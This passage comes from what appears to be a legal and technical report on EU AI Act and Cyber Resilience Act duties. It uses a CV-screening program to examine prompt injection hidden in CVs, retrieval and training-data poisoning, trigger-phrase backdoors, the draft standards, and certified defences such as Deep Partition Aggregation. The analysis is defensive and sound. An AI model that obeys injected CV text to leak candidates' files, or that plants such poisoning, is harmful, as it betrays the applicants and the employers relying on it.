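The paper is mainly about language models that write or run security software, where a single wrong answer can expose a hospital's network to attack. Ludvigsen considers an error rate above a couple of per cent unacceptable in systems that handle thousands of queries a second. That conclusion does not automatically apply to a CV-screening program, which is slower and has a recruiter at the end of the process. But the point about Article 15(5) applies to any high-risk system, and the two laws contain a response to it.

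EU law has a general principle of proportionality, under which a duty may not go further than its aim requires. The AI Act's preamble accordingly calls for measures that are "proportionate and effective". Scholars of risk regulation connect this with a test from British workplace-safety law, that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under this test, which the English Court of Appeal applied in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), an employer may stop adding precautions only when the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Safety engineers usually sort risks into three bands: those too grave for anyone to run, those that are tolerable if they are as low as reasonably practicable, and those too small to need special measures. The AI Act has a similar structure, with prohibited uses at the top, high-risk systems in the middle and lightly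 regulated systems below.

If this is the right test, a hard technical problem does not make compliance impossible, because the manufacturer only has to do what is feasible and show that the remaining risk is tolerable. Ludvigsen's own account of resilience supports this, since it describes systems that "fail gracefully", which assumes that some attacks get through. The paper also treats "appropriate" cybersecurity as a weaker standard than the state of the art and as out of line with the CRA. That is hard to accept, because the first requirement in the CRA's Annex I also calls for an "appropriate" level based on the risks, and Article 8 of the AI Act requires the state of the art to be taken into account.

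ALARP is not a perfect fit, however, because it explicitly takes cost into account, whereas Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", without mentioning cost. A manufacturer that skipped a cheap and effective safeguard would fail both tests, but one that skipped an expensive safeguard might pass the ALARP test and still have to defend itself under Article 9. The standard also rises over time. If researchers publish a better defence in 2029, a risk that was acceptable in the 2027 version of the program may no longer be acceptable in a new version.

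The proportionality argument therefore defeats the claim that no one can comply, but it does not tell a manufacturer when it has done enough, so Ludvigsen's "unknown" is still fair on that point. ALARP also leads to one of Ludvigsen's remedies: if no safeguard makes it tolerable for the language model to send email, the manufacturer must remove that function. Replacing the models with hand-written rules, which Ludvigsen recommends for many security tasks, would help less here. A rule that searches for the words "forklift licence" has no training data to poison, but any applicant can still type those words.

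### Whether openness to prompt injection is a "known exploitable vulnerability"

The CRA's ban on selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities seems to leave less room for judgement. Almost everyone in the field knows that language models follow injected text. If that counts as a known exploitable vulnerability, no one could legally sell the CV-screening program, or any other product in which a language model reads documents from strangers.

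The answer depends largely on the words "known" and "exploitable". A vulnerability is *exploitable* if it "has the potential to be effectively used by an adversary under practical operational conditions". The act does not define *known*. The draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) suggested that a vulnerability is known if it appears in a public database or if reliable media have reported it prominently. It may also be known if a researcher has told the manufacturer about it or the manufacturer has found it in its own tests.

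The case for applying the ban is straightforward, because an attacker can inject text under practical operational conditions. Applicants send in CVs and the program reads them, so the attacker needs no stolen password or access to the building. The law firm CMS says that a company exposes a model to indirect injection when it uses the model to process documents, emails or web content, and that this can lead to data theft or unwanted actions. According to CMS, the vulnerability lies in how the company has built the model into its product, so the company cannot blame the model's supplier. The definition also sets no minimum success rate. An attack that works once in 400 attempts has the potential to be used effectively if the attacker can send 400 CVs.

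Language models can mistake data for instructions. The best argument against treating this as a vulnerability in itself is that it is a property of the technology, while the CRA defines a vulnerability as a weakness of a product, not of the model inside it. If the program shows the model one CV at a time and cannot send anything without the recruiter's approval, an applicant may mislead the model but cannot get at other candidates' files. An adversary then cannot use the model's confusion effectively, at least for theft.

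The requirement also applies only "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment". In the draft, the European Commission called it a risk-based obligation and left the manufacturer to decide whether the product can go on sale securely, based on factors including the vulnerability's severity, exploitability and potential impact. A ban on every product with a language model would also be hard to reconcile with the AI Act, which allows high-risk systems on the market and requires measures against inputs that mislead them.

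Both arguments are partly right. General susceptibility to injection is not enough by itself to keep a product off the market, but a particular route from a CV to a leaked file is enough if the manufacturer knows that it works in the program as customers will install it. The tester in the opening example found such a route, so the manufacturer should close it before selling the program, even though 399 attempts failed. The case would be less clear if the successful injection had only added a compliment to the applicant's own summary. The manufacturer would then have to assess how far such compliments sway recruiters, and might reasonably document the weakness and sell the program without fixing it.

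This reading could tempt a manufacturer not to test at all, to avoid learning of flaws. The CRA largely prevents this by requiring manufacturers to test regularly and keep the test reports on file, so a file without any injection tests would itself show that the manufacturer had not met these duties. The question is still not settled. The draft guidance did not discuss prompt injection and mentioned the relationship between the CRA and the AI Act only as a possible subject for later guidance. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret either law authoritatively.

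### A definition that a tester can use

"Acceptable residual risk" is still too vague for a test plan. The following definition makes it precise, but it is an illustration and does not come from either law.

The manufacturer first names a harm *H*, such as a candidate's file reaching an outside address. It then writes a threat model, which states what the attackers can reach and what they know, and sets a budget *B*, for instance the number of CVs that one attacker can send. For each attacker *a* whom the threat model allows, let *p(a)* be the probability that *H* has occurred by the time *a* has used up the budget. The product prevents *H* at level ε if

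p(a) ≤ ε for every attacker a within the threat model and budget B.

The manufacturer has shown this with confidence 1 − δ if a product that does not meet the condition would have at most a probability δ of passing the tests. With δ = 0.05, such a product has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. A smaller δ requires more evidence. It is a separate problem how to collect that evidence when testers can try only some of the possible attacks.

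Each part of the definition rules out a way of making a product look safer than it is. Naming the harm stops the manufacturer from counting only odd model replies or only blocked inputs, when the law is concerned with consequences. The budget matters because attackers can try again. If one success in 400 is taken at face value, each CV has a 0.25 per cent chance of success. An applicant who sends 20 CVs, each with an independent chance, then succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9975²⁰, or about 5 per cent. Real attackers may do better because they learn from failed attempts.

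The definition fits the requirement in Article 9 to set probabilistic thresholds before testing. It also fits the CRA's notion of risk: ε is the likelihood, and the size of the loss determines how small ε has to be. The definition covers only prevention, so a manufacturer that met it would still need ways to detect attacks, respond to them and repair the damage.

### A wrong ranking and a leaked file

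The CV-screening program needs very different values of ε for the two harms. Suppose 500 applicants a year across all customers try to manipulate the program, and each can send up to 20 CVs under different names. These figures and the limits in the table are invented.

| | Wrong ranking | Leaked file |
|---|---|---|
| Harm *H* | A CV moves from "reject" to "invite" only because of the manipulation, and the recruiter follows the suggestion | Another candidate's file reaches an outside address |
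| Who suffers | The employer, and a better candidate who may lose an interview | Everyone whose details are in the file |
| Can anyone undo it? | Often, at the interview | No |
| Chosen ε per attacker | 2 per cent | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected harm from 500 attackers | At most 10 wrong invitations a year | At most one leak in 200 years |
| Highest safe rate per CV | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 million |

The last row divides ε by the 20 CVs in the budget. This is cautious because if each CV has at most a chance *q* of causing the harm, whatever the attacker has learned from earlier attempts, then 20 CVs together have at most a chance of 20*q*. If the manufacturer had chosen 2 per cent for both harms, it would have accepted up to ten attackers a year stealing files, and each might obtain the details of hundreds of people.

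A test team can check a rate of 1 in 1,000 by preparing several thousand manipulated CVs and comparing each with its original version. The comparison separates errors caused by manipulation from those the classifier makes when nobody is attacking it, which belong under accuracy. The threat model also has to distinguish manipulation from honest editing. One workable rule is that a manipulated CV may change the wording but may not add any qualification. The tests need real recruiters as well, since the harm occurs only if someone follows the suggestion. If recruiters catch half of the wrong suggestions, the classifier may be fooled twice as often within the same limit. But a manufacturer that assumes this without testing it is relying on people who may have 300 CVs to review in a morning.

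Testing alone is not a practical way to show that file leaks are rare enough. To support a rate of 1 in 2 million, the team would have to run millions of injected CVs without a leak, and even that would be weak evidence about injections nobody on the team had thought of. The manufacturer has to change the design instead, for instance by giving the model access to only one CV and using ordinary code to restrict where email can go. The claim that no file leaks then depends mainly on code that programmers can inspect, and much less on how the model responds to injected text.

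A wrong ranking is not always the smaller harm. If an attacker plants a backdoor in the classifier through its training data, one success benefits every later CV that contains the trigger. Someone could sell the trigger phrase to thousands of applicants, and candidates who did not buy it would lose interviews. For that attack, the manufacturer should count a successful backdoor as the harm and set ε far below 2 per cent, even though each wrong invitation looks the same as before.

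Neither law specifies who chooses ε. In practice the manufacturer proposes a value and gives its reasons, and a market surveillance authority may disagree. Good reasons would include the number of people affected, whether anyone can repair the damage, and what comparable products achieve. The value is less precise than it looks, because attackers adapt and a new technique can suddenly raise their success rate, so the manufacturer should record the threat model and the date next to it. A manufacturer that gives no value still accepts some rate of wrong rankings and leaks, but the authority cannot tell what that rate is.

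## How do the standards turn the duty into checks?

A manufacturer that has set its own limits for wrong rankings and leaked files will want an official document to check them against. For Article 15(5) of the AI Act, that document should eventually be prEN 18282, a draft standard that CEN and CENELEC sent out for comment in May 2026. According to its scope clause, the standard provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its goal. The introduction, most of the definitions and the table of contents are free to read, and the German standards body DIN sells the full draft for about €150.

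### From circumstances to documentation

Clauses 6 to 12 of the draft follow the order in which a manufacturer would do the work. The table applies them to one attack on the CV-screening program, in which an applicant hides instructions in a CV. The entries in the last column are invented.

| Clause | Subject | Possible entry for the CV-screening program |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Circumstances | Strangers write the CVs, and the language model that reads them can send email |
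| 7 | Vulnerabilities | The model can mistake text in a CV for an instruction |
| 8 | Threats | An applicant hides an order to send other candidates' files to an outside address |
| 9 | Risks | Nobody can undo a leak, so the limit is 1 in 100,000 per attacker |
| 10 | Measures | The model sees one CV at a time, and ordinary code restricts where email can go |
| 11 | Tests and acceptance criteria | Testers who know these measures try to get a file out, and a single leak means the product fails |
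| 12 | Documentation | All of the above, with the test results and the instructions for use |

Clause 6 addresses the act's phrase "appropriate to the relevant circumstances". The draft defines circumstances as short-term conditions and the environment as long-term factors. A deadline day when one recruiter has 300 CVs to review is a circumstance, while the cloud service is part of the environment. A human check that works in a quiet week may fail on the deadline day, so the manufacturer needs to record the circumstances as well as the environment. The manufacturer also has to list what needs protecting, such as the 100,000 past applications, the weights of both models and the standing instructions to the language model.

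Clauses 7 and 8 distinguish a weakness from the attack that exploits it, and each has a subclause on linking both to the measures. An inspector can follow these links in the file to find a threat with no measure, or a filter linked to no threat.

The results of Clause 9 go into the general risk-management process under Article 9 of the AI Act, not into a separate system. The same committee is writing another standard, prEN 18228, for that process. That draft contains methods for determining whether a set of measures achieves an acceptable level of risk, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. Whether a residual risk is acceptable may therefore depend on two unfinished standards. The manufacturer should also take care with the definition of cybersecurity risk in prEN 18282,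 because a note to it mentions only harm "to an organization", whereas the candidates suffer most when a file leaks. The draft's general definition of risk, which comes from the AI Act, covers harm to anyone.

Clause 10, on measures, is the longest. It has a subclause for each of the 25 combinations of the five listed attacks and the five verbs, from "prevent" to "control". A manufacturer could lay these out as a grid and give a written reason for each box it leaves empty.

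Clause 11 covers several kinds of test, including tests of resistance to poisoning, adversarial tests and red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers. One subclause deals with the events in a product's life that trigger testing. For the CV-screening program, the obvious ones are retraining the classifier and replacing the language model. Another subclause deals with assumptions about what the attacker knows, which can completely change a test result. An applicant can download the same language model and practise on it, so the manufacturer should assume that attackers know that model thoroughly. It may be reasonable to assume they know less about the classifier, because its weights stay in the cloud service and applicants don't see its suggestions.

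The documentation clause follows the structure of the earlier clauses. It has separate subclauses for circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, one subclause for measures and tests together, and one for the instructions for use.

### What counts as poisoning and as injection

Article 15(5) and the draft's scope clause both link data poisoning to the training set. The draft's definition is broader and includes "poisoning of data used during inference or retrieval processes". Inference means running the finished model, and retrieval means looking up documents and passing them to the model as background.

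Suppose the manufacturer adds a function that searches old CVs whenever an employer has a new vacancy. In 2028, an applicant could submit a CV falsely stating that the employer no longer requires a forklift licence. When a later search retrieves that CV, the language model might treat the statement as fact. This is data poisoning under the definition, even though no model was trained on the CV, so a manufacturer that guarded only its training set would miss it. If the planted sentence were an instruction, it would also meet the draft's definition of indirect prompt injection, and the manufacturer should enter it under both headings.

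The AI Act does not mention prompt injection, but the draft defines both direct and indirect forms. It says direct injection comes from "an attacker" who gives instructions to the system, and it does not require the attacker to be an outsider. A recruiter who types an order to ignore the manufacturer's rules could therefore qualify. The definition suggests that the committee expects manufacturers to deal with direct injection. It does not settle whether the Act covers such a recruiter, because a standard cannot change the law and the draft's definition of cybersecurity refers to "malicious third parties".

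The measures are less detailed than the definitions. Only one subclause, 10.6, is specifically about threats to generative models, which include language models. It is about a page long and has no separate headings for the five verbs, whereas data poisoning has all five headings over three pages. The worst harm for the CV-screening program is a leak through injection, so its manufacturer would find the least detail on the threat it most needs to address. The manufacturer could still work through the five verbs for injection, and borrow from the subclauses on data poisoning and misleading inputs where the attacks overlap.

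The draft's definition of a model flaw partly makes up for this. It includes weaknesses in a model's configuration, which covers its standing instructions and the settings that connect it to other software. Letting the language model send email to any address could therefore count as a flaw, even if nobody has attacked it yet. Gardhouse and colleagues objected that the act's list concentrates on tampering at particular points, but this definition also covers some of what a misled model can do.

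### How much the draft leaves to the manufacturer

The draft's introduction sets out four principles for reading the rest. According to the fourth, it is "not possible to eliminate all cybersecurity risks", and the draft's measures do not guarantee protection against every attack. A manufacturer that followed the standard would so be claiming appropriate resilience, which is consistent with reading "prevent" as a duty to make the remaining risk acceptable.

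The third principle lets the provider replace a technique that is not "reasonably attainable" with a different measure, if it can justify that measure in the technical documentation. This is sensible for the downloaded language model, whose training data the manufacturer cannot search. But the exception might also cover a technique that works but is expensive. Since Article 9 of the act does not mention cost, a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on the third principle only to save money.

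The promised criteria probably do not include a maximum attack success rate. The subclause on acceptance criteria fills only part of page 39, which also contains several other subclauses. That is enough space for rules on how a manufacturer should set and justify its limits, but hardly enough for limits suited to systems as different as exam marking and border control. The manufacturer of the CV-screening program will most likely still have to justify its own limits of 2 per cent and 1 in 100,000.

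The draft also leaves out ordinary software security, which it calls conventional cybersecurity. This category includes the code that restricts where the CV-screening program can send email, so a manufacturer could follow every clause on AI and still sell a program with a bug that leaks files.

### Where the draft stands

Comments closed on 15 July 2026 in Germany and on 30 July in Denmark, according to DIN and to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published the result of the accompanying vote. A catalogue entry from before the vote closed gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date and marks the draft "Not Harmonized".

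According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the two bodies agreed in October 2025 to speed up the AI standards that the Commission requested. A draft that wins approval at the comment stage can skip the usual second vote, and the committee then deals with the comments in the next version. This saves months, but the first edition of the cybersecurity standard could contain errors that reviewers have already pointed out.

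If the members vote against the draft, the committee has to revise it first. That happened to prEN 18286, the standard on quality management, whose comment period closed at the end of January 2026. It missed both approval thresholds, one based on the number of countries in favour and the other weighted by population, and ETUC reports that it drew 1,288 comments. The revised text passed less than six months later. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. A similar delay would push prEN 18282 to January 2027, so even a failed vote need not put it far behind the planned date, though this estimate rests on one precedent.

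A published standard does not automatically give a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first checks the standard's substance against the act and submits it for the Official Journal only if the two match.

Public criticism has mostly concerned how the committee works. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The organisation whose complaint led to the inquiry had asked about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on the committee, according to a European Ombudsman document. The criticism matters because prEN 18282 leaves so much to judgement, and the committee's work is confidential, so outsiders cannot easily find out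 why it chose one test or dropped another. However, the criticism does not show that any clause of the standard is weak.

### The standards for the CRA

The standards for the CRA cover the ordinary software that prEN 18282 leaves out. The first appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Its first part, EN 40000-1-1, defines terms, and its second, EN 40000-1-2, sets out general principles for managing cybersecurity from design to the end of support. More than 30 further standards are in preparation.

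*Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act*, by the consultancy IBF Solutions, explains what each part covers. Part 1-2 requires the manufacturer to assess risks and choose suitable security measures. Part 1-4 will provide the measures, probably at several levels of strictness. Part 1-3 covers vulnerability handling and should include criteria for assessing it. Under part 1-2, the maker of the CV-screening program might conclude that it must protect the classifier's weights against intruders. Part 1-4 would then describe the access controls and how strict they have to be.

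According to IBF, the series covers encryption, secure login, access control, logging, attack detection, safe default settings and updates. These measures would help against someone who breaks into the cloud service and replaces the weights, but much less against someone entitled to apply who submits a doctored CV by the normal route.

According to IBF, only part 1-3 is likely to appear in the Official Journal, and there are currently no plans to cite part 1-2. Part 1-2, the published standard that comes closest to explaining the CRA's risk assessment, would then give no presumption of conformity, though a manufacturer could still point to it as good practice. The standards on technical measures are due by 30 October 2027, according to IBF, six weeks before the CRA's main duties apply. The Commission has already extended other deadlines in the programme by three months, and a similar delay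 here would push part 1-4 past the date manufacturers need it.

Some products will also have their own standard. In August 2026 ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, began the approval process for 17 such standards (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). They cover products such as browsers, password managers and firewalls. None covers recruitment software, so the CV-screening program will depend on the general series.

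The two sets of standards address different conditions in Article 12 of the CRA, which links that law to Article 15 of the AI Act. The EN 40000 series can help show that a product meets the conditions on the CRA's own requirements. Evidence that the models are protected against attacks to the level Article 15 demands would have to come from something like prEN 18282.

### What the ETSI texts require

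ETSI has also written a standard for AI, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), which anyone can download in full. It contains 13 principles, each with numbered provisions that use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. ETSI issued an earlier version in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. The text builds on a British code of practice and on guidelines from British and American security agencies, according to wired-gov.

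The standard warns developers who train on public data that "discovery of poisoned data is likely to occur after training (if at all)". They must therefore document where the data came from and how they obtained it, and should record at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time. If someone later reports that an attacker tampered with a web page, the developer can check whether its training set includes that page.

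An inspector can check such a record in minutes, but a complete record shows only that the developer can trace its data, and every item could still be poisoned. The provision covers public data, and the 100,000 past applications are not public. The manufacturer of the CV-screening program could still keep the same kind of record, with the employer and date for each application.

Other provisions require developers to check and clean the data they use, and to do so again when they revise a model in response to user feedback. If they let outside customers query the model through a programming interface, they must apply controls against attacks by that route. The standard gives the example of limiting the rate of access so that nobody can "rapidly poison a model". Developers must also repeat the evaluations of any released model they intend to use, so the manufacturer could not simply rely on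 test results from the publisher of its language model.

The standard gives prompt injection far less attention than data poisoning. It names indirect injection only once, in the introduction, as an example of a risk that distinguishes AI from other software. Several provisions apply to it without naming it. Systems must "withstand adversarial AI attacks", and the definition of such an attack includes crafted inputs that lead to "unintended outcomes". An email sent to a stranger fits that wording better than it fits the act's "mistake". The AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, so if the language model only needs to ask for one certificate, it should not have access to the recruiter's whole mailbox. The provision closest to covering direct injection is a recommendation that model outputs should not give users "unintended influence over the system".

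A manufacturer could comply with EN 304 223 without meeting the CRA's requirements. One provision lets system operators consider cost and "their corporate risk tolerance" when choosing controls, but under the Commission's guidance on the CRA, neither is enough by itself. System operators include companies that run an AI model in their own infrastructure, so the manufacturer of the CV-screening program, which runs the cloud service, would be one. The standard also recommends independent security testers but doesn't require them.

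ETSI's two companion texts are TR 104 128, which gives examples of how to carry out the provisions, and TS 104 216, which gives guidance on evaluating a system against them. The main text gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, though the name "European standard" may lead buyers to think it carries legal weight under the Act. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under related directives or regulations.

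### Numbers, methods and legal effect

A standard can set a number the product must reach, a method for measuring it, or only a process the manufacturer must follow. The table also includes ISO/IEC 27090, a planned international standard on security threats to AI. CEN and CENELEC adapted their definition of data poisoning from its draft.

| Document | What it fixes | Status | Presumption of conformity |
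|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | A process and types of test, probably no general number | Draft, comments closed in July 2026 | No |
| EN 40000-1-1 | Vocabulary | Published in November 2026 | No |
| EN 40000-1-2 | A process | Published in November 2026 | No, and none planned |
| prEN 40000-1-3 | A process, with assessment criteria | In preparation | Expected later |
| EN 40000-1-4 | Technical measures, probably at several levels | In preparation | Not yet |
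| EN 304 223 | A process and some specific measures | Published in December 2025 | No |
| TR 104 128, TS 104 216 | Examples and guidance on assessment | Companions to EN 304 223 | No |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on threats | Still a draft in May 2026 | No |

A process standard is easier to audit than a numerical one, because an inspector can see whether the manufacturer listed its threats and ran its tests. But two manufacturers could follow the same process and end up with products of very different strength, if one limits its testers to 20 CVs and the other to 2,000. So the inspector also has to look at the limits each manufacturer chose and its reasons for them.

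Even if prEN 18282 is published on schedule in January 2027, the Commission would have less than eleven months to review it and cite it in the Official Journal before the high-risk rules apply on 2 December 2027. The manufacturer of the CV-screening program should therefore prepare to show compliance with Article 15(5) directly. It can arrange its file under the draft's headings now, which would save work if the standard is ready in time. It should record which version it used, since CEN and CENELEC warn that the draft may change without notice.

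## Can poisoning of a manufacturer's own training data be prevented?

For many CVs, the manufacturer of the CV-screening program can prove that a few dozen poisoned training records could not have changed the classifier's suggestion. It cannot prove this for every CV or against an attacker who can add unlimited records, and making the proof possible makes the classifier somewhat less accurate. The proof is possible because the manufacturer holds the 100,000 past applications and decides how to train on them. Some companies have no such data. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a recruitment system that uses another company's model without further training, so its maker can only examine the finished model.

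### Access control and signed records of origin

The cheapest measures protect the stored data. Access control limits who can add, change or delete records, and a log shows who did so. The manufacturer can also have each employer sign its applications digitally. The employer's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and signs it with a secret key. Before training, the manufacturer recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the record is the one the employer sent, unless somebody stole the key.

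But a doctored CV submitted in the normal way also gets a valid signature, and so does an "invite" decision from a bribed recruiter. Like the records of origin in ETSI's standard, signatures don't show that the content is honest, and they help most after an attack is discovered. If the bribed recruiter is caught, the manufacturer can find and delete every record from that employer, then retrain the model.

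### Filters and robust training

An outlier filter removes records that differ from the rest. For the CV classifier, it could search for rare phrases that always appear with "invite", and it would probably find 100 applications that all mention the same non-existent diploma. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) classes such screening as an active defence, which prevents an attack, rather than a passive one, which repairs the damage. A manufacturer can therefore reasonably list a filter as a measure to "prevent" poisoning under Article 15(5). However, the filter shows only that the remaining data contain nothing that matches the patterns it looks for. An attacker who knows about the search can use a combination of common words as the trigger instead.

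Robust training leaves the records in place but limits the effect of suspicious ones. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, looked at the direction in which each example pushes the model's weights. They found that effective poisons become isolated from the other examples of their class, so they dropped isolated examples during training. This greatly reduced the success of several known attacks. They also proved that training proceeds much as it would on the full data, but a manufacturer cannot tell from that proof how many poisoned records it would take to change a particular suggestion.

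In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) point out that such methods often rely on rules of thumb and have failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe a recent attack that builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated text that another model wrote. The poison survived 11 defences that work on the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. Even someone who knew exactly how the poison got into the data could not filter it out. A manufacturer should therefore not present a clean filter report as proof that its data are clean, although this result doesn't show that a filter would fail for a small CV classifier.

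### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do not look for poison at all. They limit how much any one record can do. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a number of parts, *k*.
2. Compute a hash of each record as a whole number and divide it by *k*. The remainder is the number of the part that the record goes into.
3. Train one model on each part, separately from the others.
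4. For each new input, let every model vote. The answer with the most votes wins, and a fixed rule breaks ties.

The hash must depend only on the record itself. If the manufacturer instead assigned records to the parts in rotation, adding one near the start would move all the later ones into different parts, and every model might change.

With the hash, an inserted record goes into exactly one part. The other *k* − 1 parts are the same as before, so their models are the same and vote the same way. The same is true of a deletion. In the worst case, the one affected model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the gap between them by two. After *r* insertions or deletions, at most *r* models have changed and the gap has shrunk by at most 2*r*. The number of changes that an answer *c* is certain to withstand is therefore about half the gap:

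r = ⌊ ( n(c) − max [ n(c′) + t(c′) ] ) / 2 ⌋

Here *n(c)* is the number of votes for the winner, the maximum runs over all other answers *c′*, and *t(c′)* is 1 if *c′* would win a tie against *c* and 0 otherwise. The half-brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose the manufacturer divides its 100,000 records into 250 parts of about 400 each and allows the models a third answer, "unclear". For one CV, 170 models vote "reject", 60 vote "invite" and 20 vote "unclear", so "reject" leads "invite" by 110 votes. If an attacker turned 55 "reject" votes into "invite", the two would tie at 115. If "reject" wins ties, the suggestion survives and the certified number is 55. If "invite" wins ties, the certified number is 54, because 54 changed votes would still leave "reject" ahead by 116 to 114.

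Levine and Feizi count an altered record as a deletion plus an insertion, because changing the text changes the hash, which may move the record to another part. If it does, one part loses a record and another gains one, so the votes of two models may change. A certified number of 54 or 55 therefore covers only 27 altered records.

The manufacturer can avoid the double count by hashing only fields that the attacker can't change. If it hashes the CV but not the recruiter's decision, a falsified decision stays in the same part and affects one vote. It could also hash only the employer's identity, taken from the signed record. All of an employer's records would then be in one part, so a corrupt employer would control only one vote however many records it supplied. The parts would vary more in size, though, and an applicant who sent doctored CVs to 100 employers could still affect up to 100 votes.

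### Conditions for the proof

The proof works only if the unaffected models are identical with or without the inserted records. The manufacturer therefore has to sort the records in each part before training and fix the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. The parts also must not share anything computed from the whole training set. Levine and Feizi found and corrected such sharing in existing code that they used for their experiments. The code adjusted pictures with constants from the entire set even when it trained on a small subset. The equivalent for CVs would be a vocabulary list compiled from all 100,000 applications. One inserted record could change the list and so all 250 models, which would invalidate the certified number. An inspector can look for this in the training code.

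The manufacturer doesn't need to start with clean data, as Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. If up to 54 of the 100,000 records are already poisoned, removing them would not change the suggestion for the CV in the example. The guarantee also covers backdoors in the classifier, because the program can compute the certified number from the votes when a CV arrives, whether or not the CV contains the trigger phrase.

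However, a high certified number gives little assurance if the attacker can insert more records than that. Someone who had poisoned 200 of the 250 parts could produce a large majority for "invite", and the formula would give that result a high number too. The manufacturer has to compare the certified number with how many records its threat model assumes an attacker can insert. It could set a minimum of 50, for example, and have the program make no suggestion for CVs below that, leaving them to the recruiter. An attacker who inserted 50 records could then suppress some suggestions but could not reverse any that a recruiter sees, although those could still be wrong for ordinary reasons.

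It is hard to say whether 50 is enough. Ghitu and Wicker cite earlier work in which attackers planted a backdoor by corrupting 0.01 per cent of a training set, which would be 10 of the 100,000 applications. But a patient outsider might submit 100 doctored applications over several years. To withstand 100 insertions, a suggestion needs a gap of at least 200 votes, such as 225 to 25, and only very clear cases will have a gap that large.

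### The loss of accuracy

Each model learns from only a small part of the data, so it is less accurate than one trained on all of it. Voting makes up for some of the lost accuracy. Levine and Feizi tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST), ten kinds of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which at least half of the test pictures are still guaranteed to get the right answer.

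| Pictures | Parts | Pictures per part | Accuracy without an attack | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 50 | 44.52% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 55.90% | 4 |

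Fifty examples are enough to learn the digits but not the photographs. A network of this type trained on all 50,000 photographs is usually around 90 per cent accurate. Increasing the number of parts from 50 to 250 also made the photograph classifier less robust, because weaker models disagree more often and the gaps between their vote counts shrink.

The CV classifier may fare better, since it has 400 records per part and only two or three possible answers. The manufacturer can test this by training it with 50, 100 and 250 parts and comparing the accuracy with that of an undivided model. Article 15 of the AI Act requires accuracy as well as cybersecurity. If dividing the data made the classifier misjudge an additional one in seven CVs, as happened with the photographs when the number of parts rose from 50 to 250, ordinary candidates would probably lose more from the errors than they gained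 in protection. The words "where appropriate" would then give the manufacturer a good reason to choose fewer parts or a different measure.

Accuracy falls much less if the attacker can change only the labels. Levine and Feizi's second method trains every model to learn general features from all the pictures without their labels, and divides only the labels among the models. With 1,000 parts, it classified 89.02 per cent of the photographs correctly and withstood 392 false labels. For CVs, this would protect against a bribed recruiter but not against applicants, because it assumes that nobody has tampered with the texts.

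*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that, whatever the defence, a training set of *N* records can tolerate only a number of poisoned records proportional to *N*/*n*, where *n* is the number of clean records a learner needs to predict accurately. The conjecture is proved only for certain cases. For the CV classifier, *N*/*n* is 250 if 400 records are enough. Deep Partition Aggregation can certify at most half of that, 125, when all the models agree. If the conjecture is true, later methods can improve on voting only by a constant factor, unless the manufacturer collects more data or finds a model that learns from fewer examples.

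### Later certificates

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) introduces a method, Finite Aggregation, that can give a tighter limit on how far a poisoned record can shift the vote. The original proof assumes that each poisoned record affects a model that was voting for the winner and moves its vote to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. But changing a model that already votes for the runner-up can't narrow the gap. Wang and colleagues therefore put each record into several overlapping parts, say 16, so that it affects a known group of 16 models. If 11 of them vote "reject" (the winner), 4 vote "invite" (the runner-up) and 1 votes "unclear", the record can narrow the gap by at most 2 × 11 + 1 = 23 votes, whereas the old proof would have to assume 32.

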